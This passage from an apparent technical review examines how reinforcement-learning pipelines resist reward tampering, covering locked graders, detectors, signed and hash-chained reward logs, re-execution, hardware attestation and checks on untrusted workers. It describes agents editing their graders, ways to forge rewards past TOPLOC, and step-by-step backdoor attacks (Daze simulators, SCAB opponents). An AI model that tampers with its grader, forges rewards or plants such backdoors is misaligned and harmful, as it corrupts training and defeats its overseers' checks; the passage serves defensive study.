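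The 0% in the table follows largely from the design. In the locked regimes, the runner replaces the reported score with the reference score, so no edit to the workspace script can alter the result. The rate of attempts, the overhead and the remaining leakage are more informative. According to the paper's abstract, locking eliminated tampering attempts, but this presumably refers to successful attempts, because the agents' prompt did not change between regimes.

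### How much the 50% figure shows

The 240 natural episodes come from two agents, `naive_hf` and `instruction_hf`, with 120 episodes each. Atinafu and Cohen report only their combined rate of tampering attempts, 0.5. Both agents may have attempted tampering in about half their episodes, or one may have done so in every episode and the other in none. In the second case, the combined rate would mostly reflect the agents' setup, and adding 120 episodes from a third agent that never attempted tampering would have lowered it to 33%.

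The reported rates are consistent with an all-or-nothing split between the agents but don't establish one, because the paper gives them as fractions rounded to one decimal place. The real figures could lie anywhere from 45% to 55%, a range that chance would easily produce. Rates of exactly half would be stronger evidence, since an all-or-nothing split would produce them every time. If each episode instead had an independent 50% chance of tampering, exactly 120 of 240 episodes would contain it only about 5% of the time, and this would happen with both models only about 0.3% of the time. A breakdown by agent would show whether the split was all-or-nothing.

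It is also odd that models of such different sizes have the same rate. Larger models are normally better at finding shortcuts, so the set-up may matter more here than the model. Atinafu and Cohen count any proposed change to the evaluation script as an attempt, and a model with 1.1 billion parameters may have edited the script with little understanding of its purpose.

Whether the agent meant to cheat doesn't affect the validity of the score, because an edit made in confusion can inflate a reward just as much as a deliberate one. In discussing cheating in agent evaluations, NIST argues that what matters is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood.

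The experiment shows that even weak models will change an exposed grader, and that a clean copy makes such changes harmless. It can't show how often current models would do this. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* tested 13 frontier models on multi-step tasks and found exploit rates from 0% to 13.9%, but those rates include several kinds of shortcut besides tampering. Atinafu and Cohen didn't update the models' weights, so their results don't show whether training would have made tampering more frequent. They also didn't test whether a capable agent could reach the clean copy, because they excluded attempts to escape from the workspace.

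### Detecting edits compared with other methods

A clean copy gives the right score without judging what the agent did, but a team that also wants to know whether the agent cheated needs a detector. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) compared three detectors on 154 hard programming-contest problems. The agent could edit all the files it was given, which were the problem, a solution file, a test script and a file of test cases. The agents were the coding tools of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, running GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro respectively.

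- **Edit detection** flags any change to the test script or test cases, including deletion.
- **Held-out tests** are the 30% of test cases, up to ten per problem, that the agent never sees. They flag a solution that passes every visible test but fails a hidden one.
- **A model judge** reads the problem and the final solution and decides whether the solution is honest.

Human reviewers then checked the flagged solutions. The paper's percentages correspond to 14 cases of reward hacking, in which the agent raised its score in a way the designers did not intend. In 13 of them, the solution supplied the expected answers for particular tests instead of solving the problem. In the other, the agent changed the test script.

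| Method | Reward hacking flagged | Other solutions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Edit detection | 1 of 14 | 5 or 6 deletions of the test script |
| Held-out tests | 7 of 14 | 4 honest solutions, 3 partial ones |
| GPT-5 as judge | 10 of 12 | 3 of 296 |

The judge's row covers only the OpenAI and Anthropic tools. The paper reports 12 cases for these two, although its result tables imply 11. It also gives the number of deletions as six in one place and five in another.

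Edit detection found little because the agents rarely edited the tests, and the edits it found earned no undeserved reward. Gemini's solution also passed the original test script, and Gemini deleted test scripts only after its correct solutions had passed, apparently to tidy up. Agents may edit tests more often in other settings. Gabor and colleagues note that agents made many more changes to test cases on another benchmark, ImpossibleBench, even though its instructions forbade them.

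The held-out tests missed seven cases, of which four passed every test and three failed even the visible ones. The three failures matter for counting bad behaviour but much less for training, because a failed attempt receives no reward. Three of the four that passed every test involved problems whose tests reject some valid answers or contain errors, so an honest solution may be unable to pass.

The judge performed best but could not have detected a changed test script, because it was given only the problem and the solution. Comparing digests detects such a change, so it makes sense to use both. The judge's result may also be overstated, because the reviewers checked only flagged solutions and a sample of the rest, and the 12 cases therefore probably exclude any reward hacking that every method missed. Gabor and colleagues also cite work in which judges did considerably worse on large codebases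 than on contest problems.

### Adding the grader after the agent has finished

Like *LEGO-RL*, *Train What You Deploy* keeps the tests out of the sandbox while the agent works, so the agent cannot edit them. For terminal tasks, the pipeline first checks the sandbox's starting state, then lets the agent work until it stops or runs out of time. The pipeline then copies in a hidden test script from outside, runs it and deletes it.

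This protects the script but not the programs that run it. In these tasks, the agent has full administrator rights in the sandbox and may have changed the Python installation or the test runner. Either change could falsify the result, just as a compromised dependency could.

For tasks that change a code repository, *Train What You Deploy* runs the tests in a second sandbox, newly created from the same image. The pipeline extracts the agent's changes as a diff, a list of added and removed lines, and applies it to the second sandbox before running the tests. If the diff does not apply at first, the pipeline tries two other methods. In the leap-year environment, the second sandbox would receive the new parser code but not any change to Python itself.

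If the agent's diff changes the tests, the pipeline has to copy in the approved tests after applying the diff, so that they replace the agent's versions. It should also reject unlisted files beside the tests, such as `conftest.py`.

Scoring on a separate machine doesn't suit every task. If the agent has to configure a web server, the result is the state of the whole machine, and a diff of one repository would miss most of it. Copying the entire file system to a second machine would also copy any programs the agent had altered.

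Even in a fresh sandbox, the tests must run code that the agent wrote, because they import the repaired library. The program that computes the reward should therefore run in a separate process, preferably under another user account, and treat everything from the agent's code as untrusted.

*Train What You Deploy* claims that late insertion removes the main route to reward hacking in terminal tasks. The claim is plausible, but the paper's experiments compare two training algorithms and do not measure how much tampering late insertion prevents. Late insertion also does not fix weak tests, which an agent can pass without tampering with them.

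*IQuest-Q1* describes a broader set of protections, applied before, during and after each episode:

1. The team removes files and version history that could reveal a solution. For some tasks, it builds a new container holding only what the agent needs.
2. During the episode, the system restricts network access and sensitive files, and intercepts some commands before they run. The agent gets an explanation when the system blocks a command, so it can continue by legitimate means.
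3. Afterwards, fixed rules and a language model examine the commands, their output and the submitted solution. They look for signs that the agent read hidden tests, retrieved a leaked solution or changed an evaluation script.

The first two layers also address the leakage that a locked evaluator does not prevent. The team excludes confirmed cases from training and uses them to write new blocking rules. *IQuest-Q1* describes these layers without reporting how many attempts each one stopped.

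### What training learns from a tampering attempt

How a pipeline handles a tampering attempt affects what the agent learns. Suppose one of eight attempts repairs the parser, another changes the tests but leaves the parser broken, and the other six fail. Under GRPO, the advantages are as follows.

| Treatment of the tampering attempt | Honest repair | Tampering attempt | Each failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
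| The edited tests give it 1 | 1.73 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| A clean copy gives it 0 | 2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 |
| An audit removes it from the group | 2.45 | Not used | −0.41 |
| An audit gives it −1 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0.00 |

If the agent's edited tests are used for grading, training reinforces tampering as strongly as a real repair. With a clean copy of the tests, tampering earns no more than any other failure. A penalty of −1 discourages tampering much more, but it would equally discourage an honest repair that the audit flagged by mistake. The training design in *IQuest-Q1* penalizes reward hacking and requires evidence from execution records before a model's diagnosis of a failure can affect the reward.

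Audits alone may not be enough, because they miss some tampering. If an audit misses a share m of tampering attempts, and those receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, the average reward for tampering is m. If the agent succeeds honestly with probability q, tampering yields more reward on average whenever m > q. The judge in *EvilGenie* missed 2 of 12 cases, or about 17%. At that rate, an agent that repairs the parser once in eight attempts (q = 12.5%) would get more reward by tampering. The 17% comes from a different setting and a very small sample, but the comparison shows why hard tasks, where q is low, need more than an audit.

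Removing detected cases has a similar weakness, because every tampering attempt the audit misses remains with a reward of 1. If grading uses a clean copy, tampering without a repair earns no reward, even if the audit misses it.

An agent graded with a clean copy can still learn to edit the tests. If it repairs the parser and also edits the tests, it correctly receives a reward of 1, and GRPO reinforces the pointless edit along with the repair. The agent could then keep editing tests in an environment where the grader is exposed. Comparing the digests of the workspace files at the end of the episode would reveal such edits, and the team could then exclude or penalise them.

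### Changing the learner instead

None of these protections changes the training algorithm, so an agent that found a way to reach its grader would still learn to exploit it. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) changes the algorithm with a method called MCVL, which excludes experience from training if learning from it would lead the agent to behave worse by its current standards.

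MCVL works with algorithms that use a replay buffer. It starts from seed data that contains no reward hacking and fits two estimators to it, a reward model R̂ for single steps and a value function Q̂ for the expected return from a state and action. When the reward for a new step differs noticeably from the reward model's prediction, MCVL runs a test:

1. Make two copies of the agent. Train one with the new step in its buffer and the other without it.
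2. Let both copies act for n steps from the same starting states.
3. Score each copy with the current estimators, using the formula below.
4. Keep the new step if the copy that trained on it scores at least as well. Otherwise, discard it and reset the environment.

Ĝ = R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ̂(sₙ, aₙ)

In one test environment, the agent gets +1 per step for a diamond in the goal area and −1 for a rock. A switch changes the reported reward for rocks to +10, much as an edited grader would. An ordinary agent learns to exploit the switch. With MCVL, the copy trained on the inflated reward starts to favour rocks. The reward model still values rocks at −1, so this copy gets the lower score and MCVL discards the step.

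Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, with ten random seeds each. It performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, while the ordinary algorithms exploited the flaws. They also proved that if the estimated return is never wrong by more than ε, accepting a step can lower the true return by at most 2ε compared with leaving it out. In the worst case, the estimate is ε too high for one copy and ε too low for the other.

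One of their comparisons suggests that much of the benefit comes from locking the grader. They removed the test and froze the reward model after fitting it to the seed data, which in effect locked the grader. The agent then matched the one trained on the true reward in five of the seven tasks. This approach failed where the reward model contained errors, and in one such task the agent went back to reward hacking.

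MCVL also made training on the robot tasks 1.8 to 4.2 times slower, even though it tested only steps with surprising rewards. The locked evaluator's overhead was much smaller, at 25–31%, though it was measured in a very different experiment. Copying and retraining a language model with billions of parameters after each surprising reward looks impractical, and GRPO normally has neither the replay buffer nor the value function that MCVL needs.

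MCVL also depends on trusted inputs. In one grid world, it did no better than the ordinary algorithm without seed data, but 300 training steps on such data were enough for it to work with every random seed. If the seed data already rewards an exploit, MCVL will accept that exploit. In another grid world, where a bucket makes every tomato look watered, MCVL worked only when Opryshko and colleagues supplied a model of the world that the bucket could not distort.

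An agent or intruder who could alter the seed data, the estimators or the world model could defeat MCVL, so these need the same protection as a grader. MCVL therefore can't replace locking the tests in a coding environment, where the team can keep them out of the agent's reach. It may be more useful where the reward comes from a robot's sensors or people's ratings, because the agent's actions can influence these and no clean copy exists.

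## Recording rewards and showing which code produced them

Keeping the tests away from the agent protects the grader, but the trainer still receives only a number, and a forged reward of 1 is indistinguishable from a genuine one. Because rewards are new in every run, they can't be checked against known values, so evidence that a reward is genuine has to come from how the pipeline produces and records it.

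### Signed reward messages

The reward service, meaning the program that runs the grader and reports the result, can sign each value together with a description of what the value belongs to:

```
{"run": "…",
 "episode": "ep-48213",
 "step": 14,
 "policyVersion": 212,
 "grader": "sha256:…",
 "transcript": "sha256:…",
 "value": 1}
```

The policy version identifies the checkpoint that acted. The `grader` field holds the digest of the environment's signed descriptor, and `transcript` holds a digest of everything the agent did and observed.

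If the service left the episode identifier and the transcript out of the signed message, the signature would cover only the run, step 14, policy version 212, the approved grader and the value 1. An intruder on the network could then copy the message from a successful repair and attach it to a failed one that also ended at step 14, without needing a signing key. The signature would be valid and the run, step, policy version and grader would all match, so training would reinforce the failed repair. This is called a replay attack. If the signed message includes the identifier, the trainer can detect that the reward belongs to another episode.

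The trainer should issue the identifiers itself and accept only one reward for each episode and step. The identifiers should be random, because if numbering restarted at 1 and a run name were reused, an old message could match the later run.

The same issue arises in *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* (2026), which tests cryptographic proofs that a transformer language model computed its output correctly. The worker signs its complete response, but the digest inside the proof covers neither the claimed output nor a nonce (a number used only once). The paper therefore treats tying a proof to a particular request as a separate requirement.

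A signed reward message shows that the reward service sent the value. The service's operator can still sign any value, and the `grader` field is only a claim about which code ran. An auditor who doubts that claim needs to re-run the grader or obtain an attestation of the code that ran.

### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Separate signatures don't reveal a missing message. Someone who wants to hide a suspicious reward can delete its record, and all the other signatures will still verify. A hash chain prevents this by making each digest depend on the one before:

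h₀ = H(start)

h_t = H(h_{t−1} ‖ x_t)

Here x_t is record number t, such as a signed reward message, and ‖ means joining two byte strings. Liu uses this formula with SHA-256. If somebody edits, deletes or moves record 3, h₃ changes, and so does every later digest. The latest digest therefore depends on the entire history.

Checking one record against the latest digest is slow because the auditor has to process every later record, about half a million of them for a record in the middle of a log of a million. A Merkle tree, which hashes digests in pairs until one root is left, makes the check much shorter. The proof for one record contains one neighbouring digest from each level below the root. A tree over 2²⁰ (1,048,576) records has 20 such levels, so the proof needs 20 digests of 32 bytes, or 640 bytes. For the 100 million episodes of Reflection's Beam run, it would need 27 digests, or 864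 bytes.

*A Secure Sequencer and Data Availability Committee for Rollups (Extended Version)* (2025) gives the checking procedure in code. Its rollups are batches of blockchain transactions and have nothing to do with reinforcement learning, but the procedure is the same:

1. Hash the record.
2. Take the next digest from the proof. One bit of the record's position shows whether it goes on the left or the right.
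3. Join the two digests and hash the result.
4. Repeat for every level, then compare the final digest with the root.

A chain is easier to extend than a tree while training runs. A pipeline can combine the two by building a tree over each batch of records and chaining the roots.

### Where to keep the latest digest

Liu changed one reward in the first record of a copied log of 100,000 decisions but left the stored digests alone, and the validator rejected the copy at step 1. An attacker who can rewrite the log can also recompute the chain of digests, which takes seconds for a million short records, and the altered log would then verify. Only a copy of the latest digest, saved before the change and kept where the attacker can't reach it, would reveal the change.

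The outside copy also makes it possible to detect that records have been removed from the end of the log. The first 900,000 records of a million-record chain are themselves a valid chain, so nothing inside the file shows that the rest are missing.

The reward service should therefore regularly send its latest digest, with the number of records so far, to storage where it can add entries but not change them. This could be write-once storage that another team controls, or a public log like Sigstore's. The service can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last deposit, which could be up to 60,000 records at 1,000 records a minute with hourly deposits. The trainer and the auditor should also compare the digests they receive, since the service could keep two logs and show a different one to each.

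### Running episodes again

An outside digest prevents later edits but does nothing about a value that was false when the service recorded it. Re-execution can detect such a value. In *Reliable validation of Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks*, Müller-Brockhausen, Plaat and Preuss propose storing a "minimal trace" of the environment's initial configuration (including its random seed), the starting state and the agent's actions. If the environment is deterministic, running these actions again produces the same observations and rewards. The check doesn't need the agent's model, because the actions come from the record.

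They trained agents for a million steps in each of eleven environments and compared minimal traces with full records. The table shows four of the eleven.

| Environment | Full record | Minimal trace | Re-execution time as share of training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | 531 MB | 182 MB | 0.67% |
| CartPole | 452 MB | 8.5 MB | 0.68% |
| Pong, from screen images | 94,642 MB | 7.5 MB | 6.03% |
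| Breakout, from the console's memory | 758 MB | 8.3 MB | 22.39% |

BipedalWalker saves the least space because each of its actions consists of several decimal numbers. The percentages compare elapsed time. Because re-execution ran many episodes in parallel, its share of total computing work may be higher.

An auditor can save time by re-running a random sample. If a fraction f of the records is false, a sample of n records contains at least one false record with probability

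1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f = 1% and n = 300, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. The size of the log hardly matters, so 300 records are enough even for a log of a million. A 95% chance requires n to be about 3/f, so rarer forgeries need larger samples. *TrojDRL*, the attack that changed observations and rewards in Atari games, altered only 0.025% of the training states. A random sample of 300 steps would include an altered one about 7% of the time, and a 95% chance would take about 12,000 steps. Checking a late step also means re-running all the steps before it, so it makes sense to compare the whole episode.

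The auditor must choose the sample after the service has deposited its digest. Otherwise, the service could prepare honest records only for the parts it expects the auditor to check. *PoGO* (2025), a proposal for a blockchain that pays people to train models, bases its random choice on a block that appears only after the participant has committed to the new weights. The participant must then reveal the chosen part of the weights with its Merkle proof.

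### When honest records don't match

Re-execution works best if re-running an honest episode always reproduces its record. In BipedalWalker, 5 of 100 re-simulations produced a different trace, which Müller-Brockhausen and colleagues attribute to rounding errors. The other environments had no mismatches. At BipedalWalker's rate, an auditor who re-ran 300 honest episodes would find about 15 mismatches, and forging 1% of the episodes would add only about three more. To tell forgeries from rounding errors, the auditor would have to allow small numerical differences or run each disputed episode several times.

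Language models have the same problem. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) lists several causes: how work is scheduled on the GPU, the type of GPU, the software version and how the model is split across GPUs. Small differences can grow over a long computation until the model picks a different word, and everything it writes afterwards may differ. An auditor should therefore feed the recorded actions to the environment instead of asking the model to generate them again.

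For a terminal task such as the leap-year repair, where the session is hard to replay exactly, the auditor could re-run only the grading. The pipeline would save the agent's diff, and the auditor would apply it to a fresh copy of the image and run the twelve tests. This would show whether the approved grader gives that diff a reward of 1, but not whether the agent wrote the diff.

With a model judge, a single mismatch is weak evidence of forgery. Suppose a judge passes good answers 90% of the time and fails bad ones 90% of the time. If it judges the same good answer twice, its verdicts will differ 18% of the time. An auditor who re-judged 300 good answers would therefore expect 54 disagreements with the recorded verdicts, give or take about 7. Replacing three of those records with forged passes for bad answers would add only about two more. Running the judge ten times on each disputed answer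 distinguishes the cases much better, because a good answer would pass about nine times and a bad one about once. This requires many more judge calls, and it works only while the same judge is still available.

### A ledger tested on two control tasks

Liu tested a hash chain combined with re-execution on two tasks: CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and Acrobot, in which it swings up a two-part arm. Liu trained eight agents per task in each of three ways, running each agent for 300 episodes. One ledger recorded every environment step, and another recorded every update to an agent's weights, with digests of the gradient and of the weights before and after the update.

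| | CartPole | Acrobot |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded steps | 1,725,655 | 2,544,513 |
| Recorded weight updates | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| Re-executed steps | 1,122,403 | 1,742,570 |
| Mismatches | 0 | 0 |

The verifier required the state, the reward and the end-of-episode flags to match in every bit of each 32-bit number. An early version compared only some overall statistics, which could have missed individual false records. Fewer steps were re-executed than recorded, probably because two of the three training methods produced identical agents and one re-execution covered both.

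Liu also had to fix the ledger's format. The digest of each weight update originally covered a counter and a label that had no effect on training, so two runs with identical updates could have different digests. He replaced it with a digest of a core record containing the step number, the gradient's digest and the digests of the weights before and after the update. Identical runs now have matching digests, but somebody could change an excluded field without affecting the core digest. A pipeline that needs to protect those fields should keep a separate digest of the complete record.

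The perfect result is encouraging, but it comes from small simulators on one hardware configuration. It also doesn't prove that the recorder was honest, as Liu acknowledges. A dishonest trainer could log the reward the environment returned and train on a different one. The chain would still verify, and re-execution would still match the log. The update ledger would contain a digest of the resulting gradient, but re-executing the environment doesn't regenerate gradients, so it can't show which rewards produced them. An attacker who edits the replay buffer after the program writes the log would go undetected in the same way.

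An auditor could close this gap by recomputing some of the updates from the logged rewards and comparing the resulting weights with those from the training run. The auditor would need the earlier weights, the optimizer's internal state and the order of the data, and hardware differences again make an exact match difficult.

### Hardware attestation of the reward service

Attestation addresses a different doubt, whether the reward service really runs the grader it names. Some processors can run a program in protected memory that the machine's owner can't normally read or change. The trainer can use this feature as follows:

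1. The processor loads the reward service into protected memory and computes a digest of its code, called a measurement.
2. The service creates a signing key, and the private half never leaves the protected memory.
3. The trainer sends the service a new random number.
4. The processor signs a report containing the measurement, a digest of the service's public key and the random number. It uses a key that the manufacturer has certified.
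5. The trainer verifies the report, compares the measurement with the approved value, and from then on accepts rewards signed with the service's key.

The random number prevents the machine's owner from presenting an old report. The public key's digest ties later reward messages to the attested program, so the trainer doesn't need a new report for every reward.

The measurement normally covers only the code present at startup. If the service later reads `test_outputs.py` from an ordinary disk, somebody could change the tests without changing the measurement. The measured code therefore has to verify the environment's signed descriptor before it loads the tests. Because the tests run the agent's code, the signing key also has to be out of that code's reach.

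Attestation also doesn't show whether the inputs are genuine. The machine's owner could take a working diff from one episode and submit it as the result of another, and the attested service would correctly give it a reward of 1. The trainer can detect this if it has an independent record of which diff the agent produced in each episode.

The method requires suitable hardware and a new approved measurement for each release. A large judge model would need a GPU with the same protection. The method also shifts trust to the manufacturer and the physical security of the machine. Researchers have broken several designs of this kind, some through physical access, so attestation is probably more convincing from a guarded data centre than from a stranger's computer.

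### Checking work from untrusted machines

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter language model on answers generated on computers that anyone could contribute. Trusted machines handled the training and the checking. Each round of training used 4,096 answers, 16 for each of 256 mathematics and coding problems.

The check on the model itself is TOPLOC, developed by Ong and colleagues. It compares internal numbers instead of exact digests, because honest machines don't produce identical bits:

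1. After every 32 tokens, the worker takes the model's final hidden state, the list of numbers from which it chooses the next token. It keeps the 128 largest values and their positions, since rounding affects large values least.
2. The worker encodes them in 258 bytes and sends them with the answer.
3. A validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the model. It can process all the tokens at once, which is up to 100 times faster than generating them one by one.
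4. The validator compares the values. At the standard 16-bit precision, it rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents, which give the rough size of each number, disagree, or if the remaining digits differ too much.

Across different GPUs and software, honest runs had at most 28 mismatched exponents. Adding a short hidden instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. TOPLOC classified every case correctly, but most of these tests used answers of 512 tokens, while *INTELLECT-2* allowed sequences of up to 32,000. Ong and colleagues found that numerical errors grow moderately with length, but they measured this only up to about 2,000 tokens.

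The proof for a 10,000-token answer takes up about 81 kB, and Jaghouar and colleagues found that the proofs slowed the workers by about 1%. Validation usually took less than a minute per submission, partly because it covered only a random sample of the data.

Stricter cryptographic proofs require far more computation. Ong and colleagues compare TOPLOC with zkLLM, an earlier system that proves the computation mathematically. For a 13-billion-parameter model, zkLLM took 986 seconds to create a proof for one token and 803 seconds to check it. TOPLOC added 0.26 milliseconds per token and took 81 milliseconds to validate. *Agree on the Model, Verify the Inference* reports checking a proof in 0.18 seconds, but generating one still took about 41 seconds, and each proof covers only one transformer block.

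A worker can pass TOPLOC by writing the answer with a small model and then running the correct model over the finished text to produce the proof. *INTELLECT-2* therefore adds a statistical test of the tokens and several simpler checks.

| Check in *INTELLECT-2* | What it is meant to stop |
|---|---|
| TOPLOC proof | A different model, prompt or numerical precision |
| Distribution of token probabilities | Answers written by a smaller model |
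| The answer reaches the length limit, or its end marker had a probability above 0.1 | Cutting answers short to save computing time |
| A fixed seed selects the problems | Choosing easy problems |
| Rewards and advantages lie within set bounds | Absurd values |
| The file has the expected format | Files that crash the trainer |

If a file fails, the system penalises the worker and removes it from the pool. This should deter people who want payment, but an attacker who wants to poison a few updates may accept being removed later. If validators checked one file in ten, a worker that submitted 20 bad files would have about a 12% chance of not being caught.

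The check on rewards is the weakest. The workers run the code that the model writes, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe no test of the reported rewards other than the bounds check. A worker could generate a wrong answer with the correct model, attach a valid proof and report a reward of 1. If the other 15 answers to that problem also fail, the false reward gives the wrong answer an advantage of 3.87, ignoring length penalties.

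The bounds must also be wide, since the reward subtracts 0.0003 for each token by which an answer misses its target length. An honest but wrong answer of 32,000 tokens with a target of 2,000 would score −9. Validators could avoid the problem by regrading a sample of answers. About 91% of the 285,000 tasks are mathematics problems, which validators could regrade by comparing each answer with the known one. They would need a sandbox to regrade the coding tasks.

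Subtle changes to the model are also hard to detect, and Ong and colleagues say that TOPLOC would need to be more sensitive to recognise slight fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning changes a model in small steps, so neighbouring checkpoints may look almost the same. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a later method, grail Proof, that keeps a 4-byte summary of 32 values for every token and adjusts its tolerance to hardware differences. The paper claims that workers cannot submit answers from outdated or modified checkpoints. Its security figure of about 148 bits must refer to several tokens together, because 4 bytes hold only 32 bits.

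The claim would be more convincing with a test on neighbouring checkpoints, where the tolerance for hardware differences could hide the change in the model. A slightly outdated model may do little harm. In preliminary tests with a smaller model, Jaghouar and colleagues used answers from checkpoints up to four steps old and saw rewards rise as they did in ordinary training. A small, deliberate change by an attacker is more serious.

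An attack can use genuine output from the correct model. Blagoev and colleagues had a malicious worker generate 80 answers to each question and submit the longest of those that earned the highest reward. After training on these answers, honest models produced answers more than twice as long as before. TOPLOC would presumably accept the malicious worker's answers, because the correct model generated them. A fixed seed for choosing problems wouldn't help either, since the worker selects among answers to the same problem.

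Blagoev and colleagues propose fixing the seed for the model's random choices as well, and using software that gives bit-identical results on every machine. A validator could then regenerate the answers and reject any that differed. They didn't implement this, and regenerating text is slower than TOPLOC's method of processing it all at once. Their alternative, a judge model, accepted fewer than 4% of the answers with planted phrases or false equations, but also rejected about a quarter of the correct solutions.

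Tasks with a terminal give an untrusted worker another way to cheat, because the worker also supplies the observations. In the leap-year environment, it could invent the output of a command, such as a report that all twelve tests pass. The model would respond to this text, and the TOPLOC proof for its response would still be valid because the validator accepts the command output without checking it. It is safer to run the container and the grader on trusted machines and leave only the text generation to untrusted ones.

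## Attacks and faults that pass every check

Training can go wrong even when every digest matches, every signature is valid, the agent can't reach the grader, and re-running an episode gives the same rewards. If a supplier built an attack into the version that the team approved, training can produce a backdoored model. Even without an attacker, the approved grader may reward wrong answers.

### A backdoor built into the simulator

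Robotics teams often train in simulators that other people wrote. Common ones such as MuJoCo and PyBullet take an action and return the next state, and the team's own code computes the reward. A malicious simulator developer therefore can't see or change the rewards, and doesn't know which task the team will choose. Earlier backdoor attacks, including TrojDRL, SleeperNets and the inception attack, need access to the rewards. *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents Daze, an attack that doesn't need this access.

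Daze relies on the fact that random actions do worse than sensible ones in almost any useful task. The physics stays accurate, but the simulator adds three rules:

1. With a small probability β, it adds the trigger to the agent's observation.
2. If the agent responds with the attacker's target action, the simulator ignores that action, removes the trigger and lets the agent continue from the same state.
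3. If the agent does anything else, the simulator replaces its actions with random ones for several steps. It also marks the observations during these steps, so the agent can tell them from ordinary ones.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 per step when it drives well and 0.2 on average when it drives at random. If ignoring the trigger leads to eight random steps, the robot loses 8 × (1 − 0.2) = 6.4 in reward, with γ set to 1. It loses nothing if it takes the target action. The team's reward function scores all of this correctly, because the robot does drive badly during those eight steps.

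Rathbun and colleagues prove two theorems, assuming that random actions are never part of the best strategy. An agent that behaves optimally in the poisoned simulator always takes the target action when it sees the trigger. The same agent behaves optimally in the original task without the trigger, so its test scores look normal. Real training only approximates optimal behaviour, so they also measure how often the attack works. The first three tasks in the table are standard MuJoCo simulations, with β at 1%, and the last two are simulations of real robots.

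| Task | Daze success | TrojDRL success | SleeperNets success | Return with Daze | Return without poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |

The comparison probably favors Daze, because the two older attacks were designed for fixed lists of actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous controls. On four Atari games, which have fixed lists, Daze succeeded 97.6–99.9% of the time, about as often as attacks that can rewrite rewards. The MuJoCo trigger was also just an extra number at the end of the observation, which anyone inspecting the data could notice. The two robot tasks used a more realistic trigger in depth-camera images.

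The backdoor also worked on physical robots. A Turtlebot normally crossed an intersection without hitting another robot, but when the trigger was in view it accelerated straight ahead and crashed. A Fetch robot carrying a ball to a table turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball. Rathbun and colleagues believe these are the first reinforcement-learning backdoors to work on real robots. The evidence is recorded runs, which show that the backdoor can transfer but give little indication of how reliably it does.

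Digests can't detect Daze because the malicious code is part of the original release. Re-execution in the same simulator may not detect it either. If the random actions come from the simulator's seeded random-number generator, a replay with the recorded seed will reproduce them exactly.

Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code a team can scan for malicious behaviour, but warn that scanning can miss it. Many legitimate simulators vary sensor noise, physics and even the agent's actions so that the agent can cope with the real world. An attacker can hide malicious code among these variations. Reviewers could narrow the search by looking for every place where the physics engine receives a different action from the one the agent sent.

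A team could also check one simulator against another from an independent supplier by running recorded states and actions from the first in the second and comparing the next states. In Hopper, Daze replaced the agent's actions in about 0.3% of steps, so a random sample of 1,000 steps would include at least one replaced action about 95% of the time.

Two untampered simulators also produce different results, especially when objects touch, so the team would have to look for rare, large differences that follow the same mark in the observations. It should leave the deliberate variations switched on, because the malicious code might run only when they are on. No published test appears to measure how well this comparison detects Daze.

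### Malicious agents in an honest environment

Teams often train a driving or game-playing agent alongside ready-made third-party agents. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen et al., 2025) shows that a third-party agent can plant a backdoor in the agent being trained using only legal moves. The attack, SCAB, leaves the environment, the rewards and the victim's training code unchanged.

Most of the time, the malicious opponent plays to win. Occasionally it makes a fixed sequence of moves as a trigger. In the main experiments, the trigger was doing nothing for four steps. The opponent then checks the victim's next four actions. If they match the behaviour the attacker wants, the opponent loses on purpose until the victim has gained a set amount of reward. Otherwise it returns to playing to win. The victim gradually learns that the planted behaviour leads to easy reward.

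SCAB was tested in twelve settings, which combined three Atari games, two training algorithms and two types of network. With 3% of the training experience corrupted, its success rate averaged 57%, with a low of 31.4% in one Pong setting. The rate exceeded 90% only in one Boxing setting, where the victim responded to 91.3% of triggers. The victim's average score there fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the opponent spent 30% of its steps on triggers. The ICML 2026 version of *Fox in the Henhouse* calls the figure above 90% a peak.

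Networks with a memory were more vulnerable in all six comparisons. The reward for the planted behaviour arrives some time after the behaviour, and more memory makes it easier for a network to connect the two.

Liu and colleagues describe the attack as hard to notice during training, but their Pong results support this less clearly. In one setting, the victim's score without triggers fell from 18.9 to 15.3. A team might notice this drop if it knew what score to expect, which it would not when training the agent for the first time.

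Training the victim for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents helped only a little, lowering the attack's success rate in one setting from 83.2% to 69.5%. Inspecting the opponent before using it may be easier. The attack currently needs code that tracks the opponent's reward and switches between behaviours, which an ordinary network does not contain. A team could block this form of the attack by accepting supplied agents only as plain weights and running them with its own code. Liu and colleagues suggest that future attackers might hide these functions inside the network.

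### Poisoned web pages and task data

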